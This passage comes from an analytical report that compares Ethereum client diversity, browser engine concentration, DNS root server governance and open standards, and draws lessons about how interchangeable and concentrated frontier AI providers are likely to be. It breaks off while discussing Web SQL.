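Nobody can see directly which client a validator runs. The main estimates for execution clients come from a survey of operators by Sonic, a pseudonymous developer. *Data Methodology*, a page on a widely used client-diversity dashboard, explains that reports cover 59.4% of the network. Sonic's estimate counts any unknown client in those reports as Geth. For the remaining 40.6%, it assumes 40% use Geth, 40% use Nethermind and the rest use other clients.

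This survey's October 2025 figures were 41% for Geth, 38% for Nethermind and 16% for Besu. If they used the same assumptions, about 25 points of Geth's share came from reports and 16 were assumed. Geth's true share could then have been anywhere from 25%, if none of the unreported validators used it, to 65%, if all of them did. The one-day fall in January 2024 may also partly reflect new reports. The general decline is real, though, since large operators' own figures also show it. Lido reports that Geth's share of its main group of validators had fallen to 37% by the end of 2025.

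Ethernodes' *Ethereum Mainnet Statistics* uses a crawler, a program that contacts computers on the network and records which client they report. In June 2026 it found Geth on 38% of these computers, Nethermind on 27% and Reth on 16%. But a crawler counts a company's machine with thousands of validators the same as a hobbyist's machine with one.

Data on consensus clients got worse in 2025, when blockprint, a tool that identified clients from the way they assembled blocks, stopped operating. *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot* (Data Always, 2025) instead used data from a relay, a service that passes blocks from specialist builders to validators. Only the relay's operator can see that data, and not every validator connects to the relay.

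| Source | Date | What it counts | Lighthouse | Prysm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Client diversity* | October 2025 | Style of blocks | 42.7% | 30.9% |
| Data Always | December 2025 | Blocks whose proposer used only that client | 39% | 15% |
| Offchain Labs, citing Miga Labs | December 2025 | Computers | over 56% | – |
| Ethernodes | June 2026 | Computers | 54.5% | 21.3% |

Excluding blocks for which the relay received no request raises the relay figure for Lighthouse to 45%, and including setups that combine several clients raises it to as much as 69%. On most of these measures, Lighthouse is well above the one-third target but below two thirds.

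### The Prysm outage and the slow start of ethrex

On 4 December 2025, just after a network upgrade, nearly all Prysm installations became overloaded. Over about four and a half hours, the network missed 248 of 1,344 blocks and validators lost about 382 ETH in rewards. Participation fell to around 75%, but Ethereum kept finalising blocks because that requires only two thirds. If Prysm had still had its 2022 share, a fault like this would have stopped finalisation. This is the best evidence that the earlier shift away from Prysm protected users.

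In the two weeks after the outage, Data Always saw no meaningful increase in the use of Lighthouse, the obvious alternative for people leaving Prysm. There was no sign of a move away from Lighthouse either, though the same bug there would have stopped finality, so the outage could have started another campaign. Lighthouse had been gaining on Prysm throughout 2025, and six months after the outage it was still running on more than half the computers that Ethernodes counted.

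If Prysm had about a quarter of the stake, the outage cost its users around 0.004% of theirs, or a few dollars for each 32 ETH. Lighthouse's users had only a modest financial reason to leave, since their client had less than two thirds of the stake. They also had reasons to stay. Dapplion reports in *Lighthouse Update #43* that the client has become cheaper to run and had no incidents on the main network in three years.

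Coinbase shows how unevenly operators follow the norm. It cut Geth, an execution client, to 28% of its validators but ran Lighthouse, a consensus client, on 72% of them in mid-2026. With 12.16% of all staked ether, Coinbase alone put almost 9% of the network's stake on Lighthouse. Cutting Lighthouse to a third of its validators would lower the client's network share by nearly five points.

New clients also spread slowly. By July 2026, Ethrex, an execution client from the company LambdaClass, had been running on other companies' validators for six months. It had passed an outside security audit and the standard compatibility tests, and setup tools included it. LambdaClass's *Six months of ethrex in production* names three operators that use it but says that it barely shows up on the dashboards. Ethernodes found it on 45 of 5,515 computers, or 0.8%. Reth also started small, but Coinbase then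 adopted it for a third of its validators, or 4% of all staked ether.

### What persuaded the operators?

The inactivity penalty was not enough by itself. It had applied to Geth's users since September 2022, but sixteen months later Geth still had an 84% share. One reason may be that operators didn't believe they would lose the money. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation called the penalty a "non-credible threat", because the community might refund the losses if so many people faced ruin. He favoured capping the loss at an eighth of the stake, which nobody would bother to refund. By the calculation above, the cap would deter operators more than a 90% loss would if they thought a refund of the larger loss was more than 86% likely.

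Publicity probably explains why operators switched when they did, in early 2024, since the penalties hadn't changed and several operators moved within days of the Nethermind bug. It also helped that the alternatives had improved, because Coinbase had considered them unfit two years earlier. Ethereum's supporters also warned about Lighthouse after the Prysm outage, but operators had less to fear because Lighthouse had no supermajority and the threat of loss was smaller.

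The dashboards gave campaigners a number to publicise and companies to name. The risk of being named can also discourage honest reporting. Ahmad Bitar, one of Nethermind's developers, told DL News that some institutions feared public shaming. The Ethereum Foundation gave Nethermind's developers a grant to work on collecting the data anonymously. Anonymous reports would produce better totals but make it harder to pressure particular institutions.

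Coinbase and Lido's operators seem to account for more than half of the fall in Geth's share, which was about 31 percentage points between early February 2024 and October 2025. Coinbase, with 12–15% of the network, cut its use of Geth from 100% to 28%, which lowered Geth's overall share by about ten points. Lido's operators, with roughly a quarter of the network, went from 67% to 37%, which lowered it by about eight more. These estimates are approximate because the dates of the figures don't match exactly.

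Lido has also begun to use something like a purchasing rule. In 2026, without a crisis to prompt it, Lido published criteria for assessing the operators that run its validators, including how varied their software is. Operators adjusted their setups even before the first assessment, and the shares of the two most popular execution clients fell modestly, from 37% and 39% to about a third each, according to Lido's *Staking Modules Updates*.

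Grants and similar funding mostly kept alternative clients available for operators to choose. The Ethereum Foundation (2026) renewed its support for Ream, a consensus client designed for a future version of the network. Lido let seven client teams, including those behind Prysm and Lighthouse, run some of its validators and keep the operators' rewards. According to Lido, the teams had earned about $21 million in total by July 2026.

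### How AI differs on the five conditions

Cost is the largest difference between Ethereum clients and frontier AI. Lighthouse has a team of 13, and anyone can use it for free. Writing a client takes years of skilled work, but serving another user costs the team almost nothing. A client with 1% of the market can continue as long as somebody pays a few salaries. OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget for 2026 is more than 2,000 times the total that Lido's seven teams had earned from its validators.

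The private penalty has no good equivalent in AI. An AI provider's customers don't lose 90% of a deposit for having chosen the most popular model. Ethereum's developers could write such a penalty into the rules that every validator accepts when it joins, but AI buyers have no shared rules to which one could be added.

Ethereum's clients are also much easier to swap than AI models because they are all meant to produce identical results. Feist notes that operators can try another consensus client without changing the sensitive part that signs votes. Differences between clients can still cause connection problems, as *Unveiling Ethereum's P2P Network* (2025) found, and mistakes during a switch can be expensive. Clients that follow the same specification can also fail together. In February 2025, Geth, Nethermind and Besu all had the same configuration error on Holesky, a test network. Most validators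 there then voted for an invalid chain, according to *Majority Fork Protection Through Distributed Validator Technology*.

Ramp's and Menlo's data make the use of AI providers in some ways no less visible than the use of Ethereum clients. But AI buyers rarely publish how they divide their spending, and campaigners would need to know that to single out a company, as Ethereum's campaigners did with Coinbase.

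Client teams with few users can also get money from foundations, parent companies and Lido's validators, but that support can stop. When Parity's owner gave up the client, Geth had no serious rival for years, even though a replacement needed only a small team.

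## Why did the number of browser engines fall to three?

A browser engine is the part of a browser that turns web code into a page. There were five major ones in 2013, and three remain: Google's Blink, Apple's WebKit and Gecko, which belongs to the non-profit Mozilla. Opera and Microsoft dropped theirs because keeping up with the leading engines was expensive and they could use a rival's code for free. Anyone can switch browsers for free in a few minutes, and Mozilla's supporters have urged people to switch for more than twenty years, but Blink now handles almost three quarters of web traffic. WebKit and Gecko survive largely because Apple requires WebKit on iPhones and Google pays Mozilla for search traffic.

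### Why a small engine costs more to maintain

A web page arrives as code, with HTML for the content, CSS for its appearance and JavaScript for anything that moves or responds. A browser engine builds a tree of the page's elements, works out which CSS rules apply to each one, calculates where everything goes and draws it. It also has to run JavaScript from millions of websites without letting a malicious one reach the rest of the computer. In *Statistics say you use Chrome. Have you considered switching browsers?*, Cebron (2026) puts a modern browser at tens of millions of lines of code, which have to follow hundreds of long specifications that keep changing.

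Every engine's owner bears that cost however few people use it. A small engine has a further problem, because website developers test their sites mainly in the browsers that most of their visitors use. Suppose a site earns R a year, and faults in an untested engine would cost it a fraction d of the income from that engine's users. If the engine has a share s of visitors and testing costs T a year, testing pays when

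s × d × R > T

A site with R = $1 million, d = 10% and T = $5,000 would test for an engine only if the engine's share were above 5%. A site ten times as large would test for any engine above 0.5%. An engine with 4% of users would therefore work well on big sites and have trouble on smaller ones.

When a page breaks, users tend to blame the browser. The Next Web (2018) observed that people left Microsoft's Edge, probably for Chrome, as soon as a site didn't work properly. Developers of a smaller engine then have to imitate the leading one, even where their own already follows the published web standards. Mozilla's *Competition, Innovation, and the Future of the Web* (2026) describes how market pressure turns such legitimate differences into "bugs". Once Google adds a new feature to Blink and popular sites start using it, the developers of every other engine also have to build their own version.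 If an engine falls behind and loses users, more sites stop testing for it.

### How Internet Explorer lost its lead

This cycle doesn't always protect the leader. Microsoft's Internet Explorer, which came with Windows, had over 90% of the market in the early 2000s. A group of open-source developers, led by former engineers of the defeated browser company Netscape, set up the Mozilla Foundation in 2003 and released Firefox the next year. Mozilla (2025) says in a court brief that people downloaded Firefox more than 100 million times within a year and it eventually reached 32% of the US desktop market.

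Microsoft had made this much easier by neglecting Internet Explorer. It released version 6 in August 2001 and took more than five years to release version 7. Firefox had tabs, pop-up blocking and protection against fraudulent sites, so people had good reasons to switch whatever they thought about monopolies.

In June 2004, the US government's computer emergency team listed switching browsers as one possible defence after criminals used security holes in Internet Explorer to infect the computers of people visiting ordinary websites. Nobody had to follow that advice, so it counts as voluntary coordination. The advice may have helped Firefox at the start, but Firefox kept growing for years afterwards.

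Volunteers wrote, translated and promoted Firefox, and about 10,000 supporters paid for a two-page advertisement in the *New York Times*. But Mozilla also got money from Google, which was Firefox's default search engine from 2004 and shared its advertising revenue, so Mozilla's income rose as Firefox gained users. In 2008 Google released its own browser, Chrome, and advertised it on the most visited page on the web. According to the analytics company StatCounter, Chrome overtook Internet Explorer worldwide in 2012.

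The European Commission made Microsoft show European Windows users a menu of rival browsers, but only from March 2010. By then Firefox was already close to its peak, and Internet Explorer was losing users outside Europe too. The menu therefore can't explain Firefox's rise, though it may have helped Chrome in Europe. Microsoft also left the menu out of a Windows update for over a year, and the Commission fined it €561 million for doing so.

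Judging by this timing, Microsoft's neglect and Google's money mattered most. The community effort was also necessary, because it gave users a good alternative when they wanted one. But most of those users had a private reason to switch and little need for a norm. Many later left Firefox for Chrome just as freely, and the market ended up with a new dominant company.

### Why Opera and Microsoft gave up

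The five engines Mozilla counted in 2013 were presumably its own Gecko, Opera's Presto, Microsoft's Trident, WebKit, and Blink, which Google created that year from a copy of WebKit. Opera had already announced in February that it would abandon Presto. The company had 300 million monthly users, so it didn't abandon the engine for lack of users.

Opera's *300 Million Users and Move to WebKit* gives two main reasons for the switch. Many mobile sites had been tested only in WebKit browsers, so switching would mean fewer broken pages for Opera's users. The company was also "tying up resources" by duplicating what WebKit already did. Its technology chief, Håkon Wium Lie, said in Opera's press release that its experts would do more good by improving WebKit and Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. The move left web developers with one fewer engine to test, but Opera still asked them to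 follow standards and test in every browser.

Microsoft did not announce a move to Chromium until December 2018. Its Edge browser, which came with Windows 10, used EdgeHTML, a new engine that had replaced Trident. Howse (2018) notes in *Microsoft Announces Move to Chromium For The Edge Browser* that Edge had only a tiny fraction of the desktop market, although Windows 10 ran on around 700 million devices. Microsoft (2018) gave much the same reasons for the move as Opera: more sites would work for users, and web developers would have fewer combinations to test. It also promised to contribute its own improvements to Chromium.

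Dropping EdgeHTML seems to have worked well for Microsoft. Edge now has 15.6% of desktop traffic, and it was the only browser besides Chrome to gain share in the year to September 2026. But each company that drops its own engine makes it harder for the rest to keep theirs. Developers who no longer test for Presto or EdgeHTML are less likely to notice when their code works only in Blink.

Microsoft abandoned its browser engine, EdgeHTML, even though it could easily have afforded to keep it. A technology company that trains its own frontier models could one day make the same choice and build its products on a competitor's models, so relying on AI providers with rich parent companies is risky.

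### Browser shares and engine shares

Chrome accounted for 68.6% of the requests that Cloudflare classified as likely human between July and September 2026, according to TechnologyChecker's *Chrome Market Share Q3 2026* (2026). Cloudflare handles traffic for many websites. Because the share is based on requests, heavy users count for more than light ones.

Browser share and engine share differ because several browsers use Blink, while Chrome on iPhones and iPads uses WebKit. Chrome accounts for about 25.1% of traffic on iOS, Apple's mobile operating system, and iOS accounts for 19.34% of all human traffic, so Chrome on iOS accounts for about 4.85% of the total.

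| Browser | Share of human requests | Engine |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome, except on iOS | 63.75% | Blink |
| Chrome on iOS | 4.85% | WebKit |
| Safari | 17.77% | WebKit |
| Edge | 6.93% | Blink |
| Firefox | 3.65% | Gecko |
| Samsung Internet | 1.63% | Blink |
| Opera | 1.23% | Blink |

Adding these up gives Blink about 73.5%, WebKit 22.6% and Gecko 3.65%. These totals don't account for a few minor browsers and the small number of people who use Firefox on iPhones, which could shift them by perhaps a third of a percentage point. The HHI is about 5,100 for browsers and 5,900 for engines, so the engine market is as concentrated as one with 1.7 equal-sized suppliers.

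### Apple's rule protects WebKit

Apple's app store rules require every iOS app that browses the web to use WebKit, so Chrome and Firefox on an iPhone are different interfaces to Apple's engine. Nearly all iOS web traffic goes through WebKit and makes up about 85% of WebKit's total. Few businesses can ignore iPhone owners, so website developers have to test for at least one engine besides Blink. Without this compulsion from a private company, it might take a norm to keep developers testing for a second engine.

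The rule also has drawbacks. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that it raises rivals' costs, prevents them from adding some features and leaves Safari with little competition on iPhones. Open Web Advocacy, which campaigns against the rule, quotes these findings in *What Apple's UK Strategic Market Status designation means for browsers* (2025). The CMA's *Summary of final decision* adds that Apple's restrictions seem to hold back web apps, which developers can offer without going through an app store.

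European law has required Apple to allow other browser engines since March 2024, but no company had released one for iOS by August 2026, according to Cebron. One obstacle is that a browser company would have to maintain a separate app just for EU users. Britain has moved more slowly. Its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gained new powers over Apple in October 2025. In November, its work programme still listed removing the WebKit restriction as a future step. The CMA planned to consult on engines in the first half of 2026.

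Opening iOS to other engines could help Blink more than any other engine. If Google moved its existing iPhone users to Blink, the engine's overall share would rise to about 78%. On Macs, where Apple allows any engine, Chrome has 57.9% of traffic and Safari has 35.5%. If Chrome had the same share on iPhones, Blink would reach about 85% overall and WebKit would fall to 11%.

That second figure is probably too high for the near future. Safari would still be the default on iPhones, and many people never change a default. Apple might also improve WebKit if it faced real competition. But Firefox has so few iPhone users that Gecko would gain little at first. Developers might be tempted to test only in Blink, so a rule change meant to increase browser competition might leave fewer engines.

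### Google's payments keep Gecko going

Gecko's main source of funding is Google, which owns a competing engine. Google pays Mozilla, Gecko's developer, a share of the revenue from searches in Firefox. In its 2025 brief, Mozilla told the court that a ban on such payments would eliminate about 85% of its US revenue and might force it to stop developing Gecko.

The US government had proposed this ban after winning its case that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The government argued that Mozilla could sell the default position to another search engine. Mozilla had tried that in 2014, when it switched its US default to Yahoo. Users complained, changed the setting or left Firefox, and Mozilla returned to Google in 2017. In an experiment in 2021 and 2022, Mozilla changed some users' default to Microsoft's Bing. More than a third of them switched away from Bing, and those who kept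 it made far fewer searches. If Google couldn't bid, Microsoft could also offer Mozilla less.

Mozilla has an obvious interest in this argument, but the court largely accepted it. Judge Amit Mehta wrote in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (September 2025) that ending the payments would cause substantial and sometimes "crippling" harm to the companies that receive them. He also refused to make Google sell Chrome, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025). Google may keep paying Apple, Mozilla and others, but for six years it can't demand exclusivity. The ban on exclusive deals also covers the Gemini app, according to TechCentral.ie's *Mozilla says stricter antitrust measures against Google ‘threaten Firefox’* (2026), so Google can't pay a phone maker to shut out rival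 AI assistants.

Both sides appealed. The Justice Department and a group of states want the appeals court to stop the payments. Mozilla warned in August 2026 that it might have to leave the browser market if the payments stop. The Justice Department and Google have asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

Google's payments to Mozilla matter far less to search competition than to Gecko, Mozilla's browser engine. Mozilla's brief cites an estimate by the government's expert that banning payments to independent browser makers would move only 0.6% of the search market away from Google. Exempting Mozilla from such a ban would therefore do little harm to search competition, but it would leave Gecko dependent on Google. Anthropic and OpenAI are in a similar position when they rent computing power from Google.

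### How browsers compare on the five conditions

The cost of a second engine falls between that of an Ethereum client and a frontier AI model. Cebron puts Mozilla's 2024 revenue at around $680 million, and that money pays for other products as well as its engine. OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 is more than 70 times that amount. New engines can start smaller. Ladybird, a non-profit project writing one from scratch, has about seven full-time developers and planned to release a first test version in summer 2026. It has yet to show that a team of that size can keep up with changes to the web.

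A browser maker benefits from switching to the most common engine because more sites work properly. A security flaw in Blink could affect most of the web's users, but browser makers face no penalty for sharing an engine like the one Ethereum's validators face for sharing a client. AI is probably somewhere between browsers and Ethereum. A popular model doesn't usually work better just because it's popular, but software companies may adapt their tools to it first.

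Users can easily switch browsers, which helped Firefox when it was better than Internet Explorer but later made Firefox just as easy to leave. Engines are never perfectly interchangeable for website developers, because they still differ in ways that the standards were supposed to remove. Google, Apple, Mozilla and others try to reduce these differences through Interop, a voluntary project in which they choose a list of features each year that should work the same in all three engines. This coordination makes it easier to stick with a minority engine.

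The visibility of market shares seems to hurt the small engines, because businesses use browser statistics to decide what they can ignore. TechnologyChecker, for example, calls Chrome the baseline to build against and advises companies selling in India, Brazil or Mexico to test Chrome on Android first. Ethereum's campaigners, by contrast, used market shares to persuade operators to leave the largest client. Published figures on AI use could hurt smaller providers if software companies used them to choose which models to support.

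Users don't pay for Gecko, but its funding depends on their searches. Firefox had more than 200 million monthly users in 2025, and Mozilla says many chose it because no large technology company owns it. Their loyalty can sustain Gecko only as long as someone will pay for their search traffic.

### Many brands on one base

Edge, Opera, Brave, Vivaldi and Samsung Internet all use Chromium. Their owners can change the interface, add features and compete for users without each paying to develop an engine. They can also alter the shared code, but keeping their version different from Google's takes continuing work. When Google restricted what browser extensions could do, the popular ad blocker uBlock Origin stopped working fully in Chrome. Brave kept the full version working, but Cebron lists only a weaker version for Edge, Opera and Vivaldi.

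If Google made Chromium much worse, others could copy the code and develop it separately, as Google did with WebKit when it created Blink. But a successful split needs an organisation that can pay hundreds of engineers, and Microsoft has so far preferred to contribute to Google's project. Microsoft decided against a separate version in 2018, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft is embracing Chromium, bringing Edge to Windows 7, Windows 8*.

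AI could develop similarly, with many products built on one open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. This seems more likely for models behind the frontier than for those at it. Google can give Chromium away because it makes its money from searches and advertising, while OpenAI and Anthropic make much of theirs by selling access to their models. A company that earns its money elsewhere, such as from chips or cloud services, would have more reason to give a top model away.

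At the frontier, many AI brands could end up relying on one closed model. They would be in a weaker position than the companies using Chromium, which can keep running and changing their copy of the code even if Google stops publishing new versions. OpenAI's decision to withdraw its models from Cursor shows how little an AI product's owner can do without a copy of the model. Even an open-weight model would offer less protection than Chromium, because outside engineers can't keep it at the frontier by fixing it one piece at a time.

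## Why are the DNS root servers still run by twelve organisations?

The domain name system (DNS) turns names like example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use, and the root servers are at the top of its hierarchy. Twelve organisations run them under an informal arrangement that began in the 1980s, and each covers its own costs. The operators have little reason to displace one another, because extra traffic brings expense and no income. But all twelve serve copies of the same file, so they are more like twelve companies hosting one AI model than twelve companies with models of their own.

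### One file, thirteen addresses

When someone opens example.org, their device sends the name to a resolver, a server usually run by their internet provider or a company such as Google. If the resolver hasn't stored the addresses of the servers responsible for .org, it requests them from a root server. It then queries one of those servers to continue looking for the address of example.org.

A root server gets its answers from a small file called the root zone, which lists the servers for every top-level domain, such as .org, .com and .uk. Resolvers can store most of these answers for two days, so most lookups never involve a root server, and many people wouldn't notice if all the root servers went down briefly.

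The root servers have thirteen names, A to M, each with its own internet addresses. *The Governance of the Root of the DNS* (Huston, 2025) traces the number to an early limit on DNS replies, which could safely hold only 512 bytes. Thirteen servers were considered the most that would fit. Verisign, the US company that runs .com, operates both A and J, so there are twelve operators.

Each root server name stands for many machines. Through a technique called anycast, computers in different cities can share one address, and the network sends each query to a nearby one. A participant put the worldwide total at more than 2,000 during a public meeting recorded in *Presenting the Functional Model for Root Server System Governance* (2026), from ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's names and addresses.

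### An arrangement without contracts

Jon Postel, who ran the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), began choosing the operators in the late 1980s. Huston recalls that Postel looked for organisations that were interested, competent and spread across the main regions using the internet. The operators signed no contracts and received no payment. The last place went to WIDE, a Japanese research project.

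When Postel died in 1998, he left no procedure for adding, replacing or removing an operator. The operators then met for the first time, in secret, and agreed that IANA was the source of the root zone data, according to APNIC's *Operating a root name server* (2022). They had good reason to agree, since two conflicting root zones could have sent the same name to different places.

Nobody has to use the twelve operators' servers. Vixie (2003), writing on behalf of F-root in *Root Authority*, called the operators "the most powerless bunch of folks you'll ever meet". They were important because other people's software listed their servers' addresses, and he expected them to stay important as long as they did nothing stupid.

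The operators have since made their independence a formal principle. RSSAC042, a statement from the committee through which they advise ICANN (RSSAC, 2019), holds that they must remain independent of one another and of any government, community or overarching organisation. This independence covers their organisation, finances, engineering and daily operations. The aim is to prevent anyone from capturing the system by taking control of its operators.

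### What the diversity reports list and leave out

The operators also try not to all depend on the same equipment. The Root Server Operators' *Root Server System 2026 Technical Diversity Report* (2026) lists what they use.

| Category | In use across the twelve operators |
|---|---|
| Name-server programs | Atlas, BIND, Knot DNS, NSD |
| Operating systems | FreeBSD, NetBSD and seven versions of Linux |
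| Routing products | Arista, Bird, Cisco, FRR, Juniper, OpenBGP, Quagga |
| Types of organisation | Universities, government agencies, non-profits, network companies, internet exchanges, domain registries, regional address registries |

A name-server program answers the queries, so its role is roughly that of a client in Ethereum. If a malformed query crashed BIND, servers running NSD would probably keep working. The mix of organisations protects against other problems, such as a bankruptcy or a government budget cut.

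But the report gives no shares for any of these technologies. If each operator used only one name-server program, an even split would put three operators on each program, for an HHI of 2,500. If nine operators used one program and the remaining three each used a different one, the HHI would be about 5,800. Both cases fit the published list. In the second case, a bug in the leading program could leave three operators to answer about four times their usual number of queries. Since some operators run several programs, the share of machines using the leading one could be higher than 75%.

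Critics raised this problem after Wessels (2025) announced the first edition on the advisory committee's mailing list, in *Root server system technical diversity report published*. David Conrad, a former technology chief of ICANN, replied that readers couldn't tell whether all the operators but one were running the same operating system. He wrote that without shares, the report felt "a bit like a box checking exercise".

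John Heidemann of the Information Sciences Institute, which runs B-root, answered that the details which reassure the public can also help attackers. He also thought exact percentages would quickly go out of date. Conrad suggested publishing the shares without the names, as "OS A", "OS B" and so on. This seems a good compromise, because the shares matter more than the names for judging the risk of a common failure. Another participant proposed an annual diversity index like those ecologists use. One of the suggested measures, Simpson's index, is essentially the HHI on a scale from 0 to 1.

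The 2026 edition still gives no shares, and it may repeat an omission. In 2025 Conrad noticed that the list of name-server programs left out Cloudflare's, and Ray Bellis, who works on F-root, promised to include it next time. Cloudflare's program is not among the four on the new list, though F-root may have stopped using it.

Public criticism embarrassed the operators into publishing more about themselves, but not the figures Conrad most wanted. The committee had asked every operator to publish a statement on whether it met a common set of service expectations. More than nine years after the first version of those expectations, Conrad could find only four statements on the operators' website, two of them from Verisign. Bellis added F-root's the same day, and others updated theirs soon afterwards. RIPE NCC (2026), which runs K-root, published a new one in May.

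### Why no operator has taken over

The root server system lacks the feedback loops that might tip the AI market towards a single provider. An AI provider that wins a customer from a rival gains revenue, which it can spend on a better model. A root server operator that attracted all of another's queries would have higher costs but no extra revenue. It also couldn't use the extra traffic to improve its product, because every operator has to publish the root zone unchanged.

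Resolvers also use several suppliers by default. Their software comes with the addresses of all thirteen root servers, and if one doesn't answer, the resolver tries another. Users don't have to negotiate a second contract or test whether the alternative is good enough, so nobody needs to persuade them to spread their queries around.

The operators still have to pay for the service. ICANN's Huberman calls it expensive, but there is no public figure for the whole system. In 2018 the advisory committee asked ICANN to have the costs estimated, which the committee thought should take no more than six months. ICANN's *Rec 2* lists the request as still pending. But a root server must be a small part of the budget for organisations such as Verisign and NASA, and the twelve operators have paid for the service for decades without charging anyone.

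Some root server operators also benefit directly. Verisign's .com business depends on resolvers being able to find the .com servers, so it might pay for a root server even if nobody else contributed. That would make the operators a "privileged" group in Olson's sense. Other operators may value the technical experience or the prestige.

In *SAC131* (2025), ICANN's security committee, SSAC, credits the root server operators with an "exemplary uptime record". But the fact that there are still twelve is weaker evidence for voluntary coordination than it looks, because no outsider can join, no operator can be expelled, and none has had to compete for customers.

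Huston worries about relying on the altruism of a few organisations that aren't accountable to the people who depend on them. The operators' costs rise as the internet grows, without a matching rise in income. He would prefer resolvers to keep a complete copy of the root zone, as Google's public resolver and many others already do. The root zone file includes a digital fingerprint, so a resolver can check that its copy is authentic wherever it came from. If every resolver did this, the world would depend much less on the twelve operators, though it would still depend on whoever produces the file.

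### One source, mostly in one country

IANA, now part of ICANN, is responsible for the contents of the root zone. Verisign produces the root zone file and distributes it to the operators under an agreement with ICANN. The two organisations also manage the cryptographic key that secures the zone, according to CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*. If a mistake got past their checks, all twelve operators would publish it. The operators' different software and routers protect against failures in distributing the data, but not against errors in it.

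The DNS root zone has a single source by design. RSS GWG's *The Root Server System Governance Structure* (2026) sets out the operators' eleven principles, the first of which is that a global internet needs one unique set of public names. Several competing root zones would defeat that purpose, whereas AI doesn't need that kind of uniformity.

Nine of the twelve operators are in the United States, including NASA and two parts of the US military. The other three are Netnod in Sweden, RIPE NCC in the Netherlands and WIDE in Japan. ICANN and Verisign, which produce the root zone file, are also American, so the US government has legal power over the file's source and most of its distributors. If it ordered the American operators to stop answering queries, the other three and many local copies would remain. An order to change the file would be harder to work around, because the altered version would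 reach every resolver that accepted it.

In June, India's top IT official repeated the country's request for its own root server, according to Sahdev (2026) in *Why India wants its own internet root server from ICANN*. India already hosts copies of the existing root servers, and more copies would make lookups faster and more resilient. But they wouldn't make an Indian organisation one of the operators, and there is no process for applying to become one.

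### Eight years of reform

The operators themselves proposed a remedy in June 2018 through their advisory committee. The plan, RSSAC037, included ways to monitor operators, appoint new ones and remove those that performed badly. ICANN's Board then set up a working group that included every operator. ICANN restarted the group in 2022, and the group approved a final report by consensus on 18 February 2026, after 59 teleconferences in under four years (Verd, 2026, *Root Server System Governance Working Group (GWG) Deliverables*).

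The report proposes a council with 24 votes, one for each of the twelve operators and twelve for the organisations that run top-level domains. The council would start without any authority and develop its rules in stages. According to ICANN's record of the March meeting, the report still contains no procedure for adding or removing an operator. The report leaves that procedure and performance standards to the council. The source of long-term funding is also undecided.

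Huston, who took part in the group as a liaison, thinks giving every operator a seat made any serious change practically impossible. The Internet Architecture Board, which helps oversee internet standards, raised similar objections in October 2026. According to Domain Brief's *Das IAB stellt sich gegen das geplante Aufsichtsmodell für die Root-Server*, the board warned that the council couldn't hold the operators to account but would offer them funding and virtually guarantee their place. The board wants more groups to have votes, an independent appeals panel and a funding plan before the council starts work. Netnod, one of the operators, had also argued against postponing the control mechanisms.

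Removing an operator would be politically difficult even with a procedure. CircleID's opinion article *ICANN's Ultimate Demise?* warned that a council able to revoke the US government's role would put ICANN on course for conflict with the Trump administration. In late October ICANN's Board was still considering the model. Voluntary coordination has kept the service running throughout, but in more than eight years it hasn't produced a way to replace an operator that fails.

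### Which of the five conditions frontier AI lacks

Frontier AI lacks the low cost, interchangeability and independent funding that have helped keep twelve root server operators going. ICANN runs a root server and coordinates the world's domain names on an annual budget of about $170 million. OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 is nearly 300 times that amount. Few universities or public agencies could support a frontier AI provider in the way ICANN supports its root server.

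The root servers are as interchangeable as suppliers can be, because a correct answer is the same whichever server sends it. A resolver can use digital signatures to check that the data is genuine. AI models give different answers to the same question, and no signature can show which answer is right. Open standards may make it easier to switch models, but they won't make the models equally good.

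Root server operators don't depend on their users for money, so losing traffic can't put them out of business. Google and Meta have other businesses that give them some of the same protection, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't.

Neither the DNS root server system nor the frontier AI market strongly penalises individual users for choosing the same provider as most others. The root server system can manage without such a penalty because resolvers already have every operator's address, whereas an AI buyer has to arrange, test and pay for each additional provider.

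AI does better than the root server system on only one condition, visibility, at least at the level of the market. Ramp's and Menlo's figures give a rough picture of which AI providers lead, while outsiders can't tell whether one name-server program dominates the root. The root servers work without such figures because nobody needs the figures to decide where to send a query.

The root server arrangement would work better for running a finished AI model than for developing new ones. Twelve universities, companies and public agencies could each host identical copies of an open-weight model and pay for them from their own budgets. Users could then easily switch hosts if one failed. Somebody would still have to pay to train the next model, and all twelve hosts would depend on its developer, as the root server operators depend on IANA and Verisign.

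## Can open standards keep AI providers interchangeable?

Open standards can make it cheaper for customers to switch AI providers, but they don't fund the training of a second frontier model. Older internet standards have a similarly mixed record. Anyone can run an email server, for example, yet Google and Microsoft receive the mail for more than a third of popular domains. AI companies now share several standards, mostly for connecting models to other software, but customers still have to redo much of what they build around a model when they switch.

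### Rough consensus and two implementations

A technical standard describes how software should behave in enough detail that programs by different authors can work together. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's standards, including those for email, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes many of the web's, but neither can force anyone to follow its standards.

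The IETF's motto, "rough consensus and running code", comes from a 1992 talk by Dave Clark. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains that rough consensus requires a group to address every technical objection, though not to satisfy every objector. A proposal with a hundred people in favour and five against may still lack rough consensus if nobody has addressed the five people's objections. Groups sometimes hum for or against a proposal to remind themselves that they aren't voting. In principle, then, a company gains little by filling the room with its employees. "Running code" means that experience with working software counts for more than a design on paper.

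The IETF also has a formal test of running code. *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels* (Housley, Crocker and Burger, 2011) sets the current requirement that a full Internet Standard have at least two independent implementations that work together and are in widespread use. A document is probably complete if two teams that share no code can build compatible programs from it. When there is only one program, its quirks become part of the standard, and whoever maintains it can change them.

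Most IETF specifications never have to pass this test because they stay at an earlier stage, Proposed Standard. The W3C has a similar rule and kept it when it simplified its procedures in 2025, according to PPC Land.

### How Web SQL failed the test

Around 2009, websites needed better ways to store data on a user's device to compete with phone apps. Web SQL Database let a web page keep a database in the browser and search it with SQL, the usual database language. Apple and Google added it to their browsers, but Microsoft and Mozilla objected (Lawson, *Web SQL Database*, 2014).

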